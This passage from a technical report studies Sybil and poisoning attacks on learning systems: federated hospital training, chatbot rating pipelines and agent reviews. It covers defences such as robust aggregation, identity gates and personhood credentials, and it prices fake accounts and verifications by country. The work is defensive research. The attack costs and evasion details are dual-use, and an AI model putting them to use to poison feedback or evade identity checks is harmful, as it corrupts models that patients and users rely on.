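| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Clipping gave almost no protection, because the Sybils' updates were about as long as the hospitals'. Krum's score of 0.113 means the model rated the survivor as the higher risk in about 89% of pairs. FoolsGold kept the Sybils' share of the weight below 4% in every round, because the Sybils all started from the same model and trained towards the same wrong answers. The study didn't include Sybils that both swap labels and add noise, and those might get past FoolsGold as well.

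These scores average only three to five runs, so small differences such as 0.883 versus 0.889 mean little. All the records come from one hospital system, which probably makes the ten hospitals more alike than independent ones would be. This may have helped Krum and the median, which treat unusual updates as suspicious, and hurt FoolsGold, which treats similar updates as suspicious. The Sybils only tried to make the model worse overall, so the experiment didn't test backdoors.

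Newer defences often need an honest majority too. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explicitly assumes one, because a malicious majority can define what counts as normal behaviour. FLTrust can work despite a malicious majority, but its server needs a clean set of patient records, and hospitals usually set up a federation to avoid sharing those.

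### Admitting only certified hospitals

The identity gate works like this:

1. A hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a health ministry or licensing board.
2. The issuer checks them and signs a digital credential that links the hospital's cryptographic key to an expiry date.
3. A registry, which is a program running on a blockchain, verifies the signature and lists the hospital as authorised.
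4. In every round, the hospital sends the registry a short digital fingerprint of its update. The registry refuses fingerprints from anyone who isn't on the list.
5. The server combines only the updates that match an accepted fingerprint.

The training runs used a simpler version in which the issuer checks credentials itself and adds hospitals to the list directly. In the researchers' separate tests, the full version rejected all the attacks, including attempts to reuse a credential that the issuer had revoked.

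An attacker can still create any number of keys, but a key is useless without the issuer's approval. So k is the number of credentials the attacker can get by deceiving or corrupting the issuer, or by taking over hospitals that already have credentials.

The registry refused all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to submit during training. AUC stayed at its attack-free level for every Sybil share up to 60%, whether the Sybils were identical, noisy or swapping labels. This result was guaranteed if the software worked, because refused updates can't affect the model, whatever they contain. The gate also lost three of the 31,500 submissions from certified hospitals, probably because of temporary errors on the test machine.

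Tertulino and colleagues prove that the gate excludes every uncertified identity, assuming the issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe. An issuer that carelessly certifies fictitious hospitals would make the Sybil attack possible again. The blockchain can't prevent this, but it does keep a public record of who authorised the fictitious hospitals.

### Certified hospitals that attack

A real hospital can also send poisoned updates, perhaps because someone has broken into its computers. Another test had no Sybils, but the largest one or two of the ten certified hospitals swapped the labels in their own data. With one such hospital, the gate plus plain averaging had a mean score of 0.746 over three runs. Two runs were barely affected, while the third fell to 0.480. With two such hospitals, the mean score was 0.411.

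Using the median after the gate kept AUC at about 0.893 in both cases, and the combination also scored 0.893 against 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils. The gate kept the Sybils out, so the median had to handle only one or two attacking hospitals out of ten. Tertulino and colleagues recommend defaulting to a gate followed by a robust rule such as the median.

Real hospital federations may get less protection from this combination. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on medical data split by source into four or six hospitals, regions or centres. In a group of four, Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker.

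Size differences between centres cause another problem if the server weights the median by number of records. In a set of skin images, one of six centres had 53.4% of the training data, so the weighted median was always that centre's update and the other five had almost no influence. When that centre attacked, the model did little better than guessing. An identity gate wouldn't help, because the centre is genuine and needs only one account.

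With an unweighted median, the same attack lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Malkani compared this with training that left the centre out, and found that 7.5 of those points came from losing its honest data and the other 3.8 from the attack. Without this comparison, an operator might wrongly conclude that the median had failed.

The median can also do worse than plain averaging when nobody attacks. It did better in the simulated hospitals, but on the skin images it scored 44.3%, compared with 49.6% for plain averaging. It can make an attack more damaging, too. On heart disease records from four hospitals, Malkani tested an attacker who kept every parameter within one standard deviation of the honest average. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the median and 0.3 points under plain averaging.

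Malkani found a better balance with centred clipping, which limits how far each update can be from a shared reference point. In its unweighted form, it barely reduced performance when there was no attack. When the largest hospital attacked, the damage beyond losing that hospital's data was at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data, but 8.7 on a third dataset, which covered breast cancer.

### Blockchain or ordinary certificates

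On a local test machine, the gate added about 1% to training time. At the prices the study assumed, a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum blockchain ($2,800 for 100 rounds) and about $0.14 on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. An Ethereum test network took about 10.6 seconds to confirm a submission, twice as long as a hospital's training in a round, so hospitals there would have to begin the next round while they waited.

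Ordinary digital certificates, like those that websites use, could keep Sybils out without the blockchain. The issuer could give one to each hospital, and the server could refuse connections from anyone without one. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this would work just as well against Sybils, with negligible overhead. NVIDIA already supplies certificates with FLARE, its federated learning software, and they expire after 360 days. NVIDIA's security overview lists Sybil attacks among the threats to these systems and mentions hospitals and banks as users.

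The blockchain lets every member see which hospitals the issuer authorised and which updates the registry accepted. With certificates, members have to rely on the server operator's logs. Even with the blockchain, they have to trust the server to combine exactly the accepted updates. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* describes an earlier system, swarm learning, that also admits members through a program on a blockchain. Its members, however, elect one of themselves to combine the updates and change who does this during training. For a consortium that already trusts one operator, certificates are simpler and cheaper.

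### Services that can't list their users

The gate suits hospitals because public authorities already license them. Schools and employers also know who their members are, so they could run a similar gate for their own systems. But no licensing body lists the people who may rate a chatbot or use a phone keyboard. Identity checks for the general public exist, but they make a weaker gate if one person can pass them several times.

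The failure of outlier rules when attackers make up half the participants does carry over to consumer services. If anyone can sign up, an attacker can reach half by opening as many accounts as there are honest participants. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the attackers' share of each round matters, not their share of the whole population. Suppose attackers hold 30% of all accounts and each round uses ten at random. They would fill at least half the places in about 15% of rounds. With 6,500 random phones per round, as in Gboard, this would practically never happen. But the sample might not be random. Gboard's earlier system, for example, favoured phones that were available more of the time. Someone who controlled the server could also fill a round with fake or hijacked devices, as *Advances and Open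 Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns.

An imperfect consumer gate could still be useful if an outlier rule follows it. Suppose a round includes 10,000 honest people with one account each, and an identity check allows up to five accounts per person. An attacker would need 2,000 people's identities to match the number of honest accounts.

But the median works poorly for services that need to learn from minorities. In a keyboard model, some parameters change only when a person types a particular word. If fewer than half the users in a round have typed it, most phones send zero for those parameters, so the median is zero and the model learns nothing about the word from that round. The median would stop a group of Sybils from promoting a restaurant's name, but also stop the keyboard from learning the vocabulary of a small town or a minority dialect.

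## What an extra identity costs, and the checks that raise the price

A hospital federation can refuse anyone without a licence, but many services that learn from the public accept anyone who can receive a text message. For these services, the price of an extra account, p, is close to the price of passing the text-message check. Researchers now track this price daily, and it is around ten cents for many platforms.

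### The Cambridge index of verification prices

Most platforms text new users a code to verify that a person is signing up. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards and virtual phone numbers sell these verifications in bulk. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek and colleagues (2025) present the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of a verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Their software collects prices and stock levels from four or five of the larger vendors. The index averages these prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock (COTSI, *Methodology*).

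The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table shows what three of the attacks from earlier sections would cost at those prices. Submitting 100 false chat ratings takes 100 accounts if each is limited to one rating. The Arena attack needs 450 accounts if each is limited to 100 interactions, and 4,500 if each is limited to ten.

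| Country of the phone number | Average price | 100 accounts | 450 accounts | 4,500 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 | $36 | $360 |
| UK | $0.10 | $10 | $45 | $450 |
| US | $0.26 | $26 | $117 | $1,170 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 | $1,458 | $14,580 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 | $2,219 | $22,185 |

At the UK price, the 450 accounts cost about a tenth as much as the classifier that the Arena attacker has to train, and at the Japanese price about five times as much. But an attacker can usually choose the cheapest country. Most readers won't notice, for example, that a Facebook account commenting on a US election was registered in Russia. The Japanese price therefore protects a service only if the service treats Japanese numbers differently from others.

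A phone number's country matters on WhatsApp and Telegram because both display users' numbers, which makes a foreign account stand out. Verification cost an average of $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram, compared with $0.10 on X and Instagram and $0.12 on Amazon. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but no such link appeared for Facebook or Instagram.

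Some purchased numbers also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts too, a price of $0.26 per attempt would become $1.24 per working account from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which are cheap but often carry data that platforms can use to block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks much like a real customer's.

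An operator can raise p, the price of an extra identity, by checking the phone carrier, as Community Notes does. Manipulating one note with about ten accounts costs an estimated $30, or roughly $3 per account, which is 30 times the average price of an ordinary phone verification on X.

The index covers only the phone check, so an account with an established history should cost more. But an attacker may not need to own accounts. COTSI cites an earlier test in which ten euros bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At that rate, 100 likes cost ten cents. The price is low because the seller can use the same accounts for many customers. In a 2025 experiment described on Small Wars Journal, researchers bought fake engagement on seven major platforms and received more than 100,000 interactions from over 30,000 accounts. That is about three interactions per account, so even a fairly tight rate limit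 might not have stopped most of them.

Vendors also reuse SIM cards. Dek told the university that one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from popular apps and sell its use on other platforms cheaply. Maleki and colleagues analysed this kind of sharing. A platform that allows only one account per number prevents reuse on its own site but still benefits little from the card's full price.

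### How many accounts real networks have held

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which wanted Claude's answers as training data for their own models. The companies reached Claude through services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and the services replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

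The aim was to copy Claude, and Anthropic doesn't report any attempt to change what Claude learned, so the case is evidence of how large k can be, not of poisoned feedback. The 20,000 accounts also carried requests from unrelated customers, who would have had no common goal. Still, at one rating per account, an attacker needs 100 accounts to submit 100 false ratings, and whoever ran these accounts had 200 times that many.

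Moonshot had about 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. A lifetime cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have required at least 3,400 accounts, but the reseller's network was already several times larger than that.

Anthropic found the accounts partly through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and huge numbers of similar prompts. An attacker who needs only 100 ratings would leave much less evidence.

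Identities are cheaper still on a blockchain with no sign-up check. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol that lets AI agents register and collect reviews from clients. Any blockchain address can review any agent it doesn't own or operate. To get another identity, a reviewer only has to create an address and add enough money to cover transaction fees. The study covers three blockchains from the protocol's launch in early 2026 until May 13.

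| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of submitting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews that came from them | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose addresses first received money from the same source. An organisation that funds addresses for many separate users would create the same pattern, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. But many of those flagged gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent.

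BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, who wrote 29,444 reviews. About 45 flagged addresses therefore supplied nearly all of them, and they didn't need more accounts because there was no rate limit. On Base, one address reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. A cap per address would stop this, but attackers could get around it by creating more addresses for a fraction of a cent each.

Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the influence of each funder, or each group of linked addresses, instead of each address. An attacker could respond by keeping the sources of money separate, which would raise p but wouldn't limit k.

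### Phone numbers and identity documents

A phone check raises p from a fraction of a cent to somewhere between eight cents and five dollars. It doesn't limit k, because an attacker can keep buying phone numbers. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues point out in *Personhood credentials* that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys aren't scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

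Governments can make phone numbers more expensive. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors use. Russia banned registering accounts for other people, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications, but vendors based in Russia still sold verifications from other countries. National rules protect a global service only if enough countries adopt them or the service refuses numbers from countries that don't.

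Photo ID rules for SIM cards also affect people who have nothing to do with manipulation. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite. Others have documents but rely on an anonymous phone number for their safety.

An operator can check documents itself, for example by asking for a selfie with a driver's licence. If it rejects duplicates, k can't exceed the number of identities the attacker can steal, rent or forge. But software can now generate a convincing image of a person holding a licence, and criminals sell photos of real people holding their passports. If the check relies on images, p is therefore the price of a good fake or a stolen photo.

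Honest users give up much more privacy with this check than with a phone number. A chatbot company that used it to limit ratings would hold legal names alongside private conversations. The data may also end up with a few outside firms. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites research on US states that require age checks, where one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify visitors. That provider often requires face photos, government IDs and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

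### Fees, deposits and puzzles

A sign-up fee adds directly to p, and an attacker pays it k times while an honest user pays it once. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why this advantage may still not be enough.

In their model, players meet random partners and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. If new names are free, a player can cheat, discard the name and return as an apparent newcomer. A fee for each new name removes the temptation if it is larger than the gain from cheating.

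An entry fee is hard to set because people value money differently. In one example, players stay for ten periods on average, and a given sum matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a wealthy one. A lifetime of cooperation is worth 10, so a poor player won't pay more than 10 to join. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating, and the fee matters only a hundredth as much to them, so it has to be more than 100 to deter them. Any fee high enough to stop the wealthy player from cheating therefore keeps the poor one out.

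The problem is probably worse in systems that learn from ratings, because honest raters get little in return. Few people would pay even $1 to give a chatbot a thumbs-up. A $5 fee on Arena would add $2,250 to the cost of 450 accounts. Someone might be willing to pay that, since a single prediction market on Arena's rankings has drawn about $1.85 million in trades.

A refundable deposit costs honest users less, but they still need the money up front. It also requires someone to decide who has misbehaved. Xiong and colleagues suggest a stake that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their review. That could work for a false claim about a service, but poisoned ratings are hard to distinguish from unusual opinions. If nobody detects the attack, the attacker gets the deposits back and can reuse them.

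Asking for a payment card without charging it is cheaper for users, but it excludes people without cards. Adler and colleagues note that attackers can get around this check with virtual cards. Payments may be more useful for showing which accounts are connected, as they did in Anthropic's investigation of DeepSeek. This also reduces privacy, since a card usually identifies its owner.

Puzzles require effort from users instead of money. By 2010, according to Porcelli, people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand. At that price, a CAPTCHA before each of the 45,000 interactions in the Arena attack would add $45. Software can now pass every challenge in one version of Google's reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. The puzzles have also become harder for people, and sites give them most often to those who share a network address or use Tor, which hides their address.

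A sign-up puzzle only has to be solved once per identity. *Proof of Commitment* (2026) instead proposes a blockchain in which participants' influence depends on their continuing human effort, so every extra identity needs regular attention. The paper acknowledges that people could still maintain large numbers of identities, sell them or delegate them, and that the system might unfairly penalise participants with unreliable internet access.

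### Waiting periods and the cost of being new

A waiting period raises p less than its length suggests, because an attacker can age many accounts at the same time. Community Notes requires an account to be six months old, but 1,000 accounts opened today will all meet that requirement in six months. The wait mainly adds the risk that the operator will find some of the accounts in the meantime. An attacker can also avoid the wait by buying older accounts. The Cambridge team found that smaller vendors resell existing accounts or build them up by hand.

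A period of low trust is harder to get through if the account has to do something useful to end it, as in the Influence Limiter and DSybil. Friedman and Resnick analyse a simple version in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment from established members. Players who cheat and return under a new name have to go through this again, so they do better by keeping their old name.

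In the model, these dues reduce the average payoff by a share

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

where α is the fraction of players who leave and are replaced each period. If people stay for ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and the loss is about 5%. If they stay for only four, it is about 14%. Communities that people use briefly therefore lose the most, and those are also the communities where an honest person is most often a newcomer.

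If nobody ever made a mistake, a community could avoid this loss by trusting newcomers and threatening to end all cooperation if anyone cheated. In practice, a lost connection or one malicious player could trigger that threat and ruin the community. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first, so some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable as long as people can change names freely.

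Players in this model use one name at a time, so the result is about escaping a bad reputation rather than running thousands of accounts together. Someone with many accounts may be able to automate the dues, since a language model can write harmless reviews or rate popular films for weeks, and this costs less as models get cheaper.

Dues also make established accounts more valuable to thieves, because a hijacked account has a genuine record and immediately gives the thief influence that a new account might take months to earn. As with the Influence Limiter, honest people who rate only occasionally may never earn much influence.

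### Counting links instead of accounts

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a voting system that relies on honest users' willingness to vouch for someone, which money buys less directly. Users form links with people they know, and both sides have to agree. An attacker can link any number of Sybils to one another, but can connect them to the rest of the network only if honest users accept links with them.

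To count the votes on an article, SumUp starts from a trusted user, called the collector:

1. It sets a maximum number of votes to collect, based on roughly how many honest people have voted.
2. It hands out that many tickets, starting with the users closest to the collector. The capacity of each link is the number of tickets that passed along it plus one.
3. It looks for paths from the collector to the voters. Each vote it counts uses up one unit of capacity on every link along its path.

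Links far from the collector receive no tickets, so each can carry only one vote. If an attacker has 10,000 Sybils but only 30 links from honest users, about 30 of the Sybils' votes count. The number of these links therefore limits the attacker's influence, whatever the value of k. An earlier system, SybilLimit, would have allowed 10 to 30 false votes per link on a site with a million users.

SumUp works well when only a small fraction of users vote on each item. On Digg, 99% of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, or about 1% of active users. SumUp could therefore hand out few tickets, which left most links with a capacity of one. In tests on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr, it still collected more than 90% of honest votes. When Tran and colleagues applied it to Digg's voting records, it flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious. They inspected a sample by hand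 and estimated that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong signs of a Sybil attack.

The limit holds with high probability, but an attacker who happens to have a link close to the collector can get more votes through, because links there have more capacity. SumUp reduces this risk by lowering the capacity of links that repeatedly carry votes the collector has marked as bad.

A more basic weakness is the assumption that links are hard to get. An attacker with a plausible profile and some patience can collect them if users accept requests from strangers. Hijacking an account also gains an attacker more than it would under clipping, where a stolen account gives control of only one contribution. Someone who steals an account that 200 honest users trust gains up to 200 links and can put that many Sybils behind it.

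SumUp may not count the votes of honest people with few connections, and newcomers can't vote effectively until somebody vouches for them. The operator also needs a map of who knows whom, which is sensitive. Digg had one because its users added each other as friends. People who vote on Arena or rate chatbot answers usually have no such links, and asking them to name their friends would be a big request for a single vote or rating.

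### One credential per person

Friedman and Resnick proposed a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier" as a solution. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one for a particular community. The person proves who they are, and the intermediary signs the identifier without seeing it. This is called a blind signature, and it works like signing a sealed envelope with a letter and carbon paper inside. The signature comes through onto the letter, so the person can later show the signed identifier.

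Modern personhood credentials extend this idea to many services. In the design Adler and colleagues describe, the holder has a different pseudonym at each service. A service can tell whether a credential has already been used there, but neither the service nor the issuer can track the holder across services. So far in this section, k has depended on what an attacker can afford. A credential lets the operator set the number of accounts per person, so an attacker who wants more accounts has to find more people.

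World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, is the largest system based on biometrics. Its Orb, a spherical camera, photographs a person's face and irises, and the system checks that the person hasn't enrolled before. World says about 18 million people have enrolled. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reported that in October 2026 World opened a service that lets people on Zoom calls prove they are human. World also offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices. It launched tools for banks and AI agents the same month, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

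World still has far too few users to be the only identity check for a mass-market product. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even if all 18 million World users had Gboard, requiring World verification would exclude more than 98% of Gboard's users.

**European wallets.** Governments already keep lists of people, so they could reach far more. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, containing identity data that is unique to each person within that state. Porcelli proposes that a wallet prove its owner's identity to an issuer, which then signs a fixed number of anonymous tokens. A person spends a token to open a session on a website. If a site accepts several issuers and issuer i gives out $k_i$ tokens per period, one person can appear there as at most

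$$N \le \sum_i k_i$$

different visitors in that period.

However, today's wallets can't enforce this limit. The issuer knows each wallet by a pseudonym, and current specifications let a user hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer or delete one and create another, so a person can return for more tokens as often as they like. The issuer could instead recognise the underlying identity document, but that depends on the traceability that Porcelli wants to avoid, and it stops working once wallets show each copy of the document only once. The EU's technical framework keeps a limit on pseudonyms as a long-term requirement. Until wallets support one, having a unique identity in a government register doesn't limit how many accounts a person can open on a website.

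The limit also depends on honest issuers. One dishonest issuer can sign tokens without checking anyone, which allows unlimited identities on every site that accepts its tokens. The certified hospitals faced the same risk, but a consumer site may have to trust issuers in dozens of countries.

### Rented credentials

A credential can prove that a person enrolled, but not that the same person still controls the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if people can use one credential to verify many accounts, since they could then hand the accounts to bots. On Idena, puppeteers built pools of paid participants even though each person could have only one identity.

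The price of an account then depends on how much people charge to lend their credentials. Suppose, for illustration, that they charge $5 and a service allows three accounts per credential. An attacker who needs 450 accounts must pay 150 people $750 in total, compared with $45 for phone verifications at the UK price. Finding and managing 150 people may be a bigger obstacle than the money, because any of them could report the scheme.

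If a service allows one account per person, lenders can't use it themselves while somebody else has their place. But a person who never intended to vote on Arena loses nothing by renting out their place. In Porcelli's design, nobody can trace a rented token back to its owner, because the protection that hides honest readers covers sellers too.

The periodic checks that help against hijacking also make it harder to rent out credentials, but they require more biometric data or more of the user's time. World's Face Auth compares faces on the user's own phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a separate draft design for World in which a protected cloud server does the matching and has access to the raw biometric data. Frequent checks may catch more rented credentials, but each one could also expose data or wrongly lock someone out.

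### Who can't or won't get a credential

People without government documents can't easily use a system that relies on them, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. About 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. *ShadowPath* (2026), a design for checking whether a credential is still valid, lists others at risk of delay or exclusion, including people with weak devices, poor connections or accessibility needs. Its ethics section recommends that services offer an alternative and never treat a failed check as proof of misconduct.

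Others may choose not to enrol even if they can. Adler and colleagues worry that people will fear that what they write could be linked to their legal identity, even if the cryptography prevents it. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look less trustworthy than everyone else's. Employees whose company installs an Orb may find it hard to refuse.

Issuers can also have their own interests. World has a cryptocurrency, and Torpey reports that some of the first financial firms set to try its Zoom service had also bought the token, either directly or through their crypto arms. Adler and colleagues suggest audits and a choice of issuers to limit issuers' power.

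A service can exclude fewer people by making the credential optional and limiting the combined influence of everyone without one. For example, it could clip all contributions to length C, then give verified users 90% of the weight in the average and unverified users 10%. Together, unverified accounts could then contribute at most 0.1 C per round, however many an attacker had. But if Sybils filled most of that 10%, honest people without credentials would lose almost all their influence.

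## How the assumed number of accounts enters a safety argument

An operator who claims that nobody can manipulate its system has to choose a value of k, the number of accounts the system must withstand, and defend that choice. The price of an extra account isn't enough to determine k. Engineers in other industries would defend such a choice in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

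### What a safety case contains

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their AI safety frameworks.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for safety cases with three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it usually relies on assumptions that the evidence doesn't cover.

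Aircraft software doesn't change after certification, but AI systems change with retraining, which can invalidate earlier safety evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests at deployment, whereas engineers in other fields maintain the safety argument from design until they retire the system. A model that learns from its users every day has no final version to test, so its safety case has to cover changes that users haven't caused yet. Limiting each actor's influence is one way to do that.

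### A bounded-influence argument, step by step

The claim is that no actor can shift a given behaviour by more than D in period T if each actor has at most k accounts. The behaviour might be how often a coding model turns off a security check, with D set at one percentage point and T at a month. Suppose the system averages clipped contributions from n accounts and makes R updates in period T. The table shows each step of the argument and what happens to it if an actor has ten times as many accounts as the operator assumed.

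| Step | Evidence | If the actor has 10k accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No account contributes more than length C to an update | The server's code, and tests of it | Still true |
| 2. The system makes at most R updates in period T | The release schedule | Still true |
| 3. One actor controls at most k accounts | Account prices, identity checks, past investigations | False |
| 4. One actor can therefore directly move the parameters by at most RkC/n | Arithmetic from steps 1 to 3 | The real limit is ten times higher |
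| 5. A movement of that size, with its effects on later contributions, changes the behaviour by at most D | Trial attacks with k coordinated accounts | The trials didn't cover a movement this large |

If an actor has more than k accounts, the claim is still strictly true, because it covers only actors with k accounts or fewer. But the operator can no longer conclude that nobody can shift the behaviour by more than D. The operator may not notice the problem, because the software still passes its tests and every account stays within its limit.

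The argument also assumes that an attacker can reach the model only through accounts. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60. The attack changes the content behind some of the collection's web links, so it needs no user accounts. An operator who also trains on public web data needs a separate safety argument for that data.

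### Published safety cases and standards

No published AI safety case, standard or official guidance on poisoning appears to state how many accounts one actor may hold.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed claims and evidence to argue that a hypothetical developer's safeguards stop an AI assistant from giving novices dangerous help. These safeguards include identity checks and account bans. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, to get around the identity checks, and adds the time this takes to its estimate of the effort misuse requires. Measuring this time makes sense for misuse, where one account at a time is enough to get a dangerous answer, but it doesn't limit how many accounts someone can use together.

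Clymer and colleagues dismiss data poisoning because nobody who might poison the model would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. Even if they are right, the same argument fails for a product ranking or a fact-checking programme, since plenty of people would like to change those.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the European standards body ETSI adopted in December 2025, requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It lists rate limits on customers' access to a model as an example of a control against rapid poisoning. It also recommends analysing logs for signs of poisoning and testing whether a model's outputs give users unintended influence over the system. It does not require developers to limit how many accounts each actor can hold or to state the number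 they assume.

Technical work on poisoning often states a limit, but usually on the amount of malicious data rather than the number of accounts. NIST mentions an intrusion detector whose designers assumed that less than 2% of the data was malicious. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies models against several kinds of attacker, including one who can change a small number of training examples in any way. To use such a certificate for user ratings, an operator has to convert examples into accounts. If the certificate covers 200 poisoned examples and each account can submit five ratings, it covers an attacker with up to 40 accounts.

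The clearest statements about identities come from systems described earlier. Resnick and Sami include the number of fake identities in their definition of robustness. Tertulino and colleagues list the assumptions behind their identity gate, because their proof uses each one, and state that their threat model excludes certified hospitals that poison their own updates. An operator could likewise list the assumptions behind its choice of k and the attacks it excludes.

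### What doubling k does to each guarantee

How much an error in k matters depends on the guarantee. The table below uses the bounds from earlier sections.

| Guarantee | With k accounts | With 2k accounts | Effect of doubling k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped average of a million accounts | 1,000 accounts can shift it by 0.001 C | 2,000 can shift it by 0.002 C | Doubles the possible shift |
| Median with 1,000 honest accounts | With 600 attacking accounts, it stays within the range of honest values | With 1,200, the attacker can choose it | Removes the guarantee if the attacker reaches half |
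| Differential privacy with ε = 1 | 5 accounts can make an outcome up to 148 times as likely | 10 can make it up to 22,026 times as likely | Squares the multiplier |
| Influence Limiter, designed for the number that attack (B = 1) | At 1,000 identities, log₂(k/B) is about 10 | At 2,000, it is about 11 | Slightly increases the information lost from each honest rater |
| Influence Limiter, designed for 1,000 identities (B = 1) | 1,000 identities can do damage of 1 | 2,000 can do damage of 2 | Doubles the possible damage |

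These differences affect how much an operator must give up for a safety margin. Suppose its best guess is 1,000 Sybil accounts, but it wants to be safe against 10,000. With a clipped average, it can cut C to a tenth, which also shrinks every honest contribution longer than the new bound. With differential privacy, it has to cut ε to a tenth, which requires much more noise or many more users. With the Influence Limiter, an honest newcomer needs only about three more correct ratings to reach full influence. The median needs no change if there are well over 10,000 honest accounts, but if there are fewer, no setting will help.

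A rough estimate of k may therefore be good enough for a safety case based on the Influence Limiter. A case based on differential privacy needs a much more precise estimate, although known attacks on private models do far less damage than the bound allows.

### An invented example with a million accounts

Suppose a company retrains a chat model on user feedback, and a million accounts count equally in each update. The company finds in tests that the model's behaviour stays acceptable as long as coordinated accounts make up less than 0.5% of the total. It therefore has to show in its safety case that no actor controls 5,000 or more accounts.

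At $0.10 an account, 5,000 accounts cost $500. To make the attack cost $1 million, the company would have to raise the price to $200 per account. That is about 40 times the average price of a phone verification in Japan, the most expensive country in the earlier comparison. If the company charged this as a sign-up fee, a million honest users would pay $200 million in total.

If the million accounts are all honest and the attacker adds more, the threshold is slightly higher. Maleki and colleagues give a formula for the number of accounts an attacker needs to reach a share τ alongside N honest accounts:

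$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\tau N}{1-\tau} \right\rceil$$

In a system with one million accounts, an attacker seeking 0.5% of the total must create 5,026 new accounts or hijack 5,000 existing ones, because new accounts increase the total. The difference matters more for a median, where the attacker needs half the accounts and must create a million or hijack 500,000.

Multiplying the number of accounts by the price of a phone number or device can also overstate the cost of an attack, because one number or device may support several accounts. Using phone-verification prices from 2013 and 2014, Maleki and colleagues found that this calculation overstated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. At those ratios, the $500 attack would cost about $116 to $309. If the company required a $200 device but let five accounts share it, 5,000 accounts would cost $200,000, far short of the $1 million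 target.

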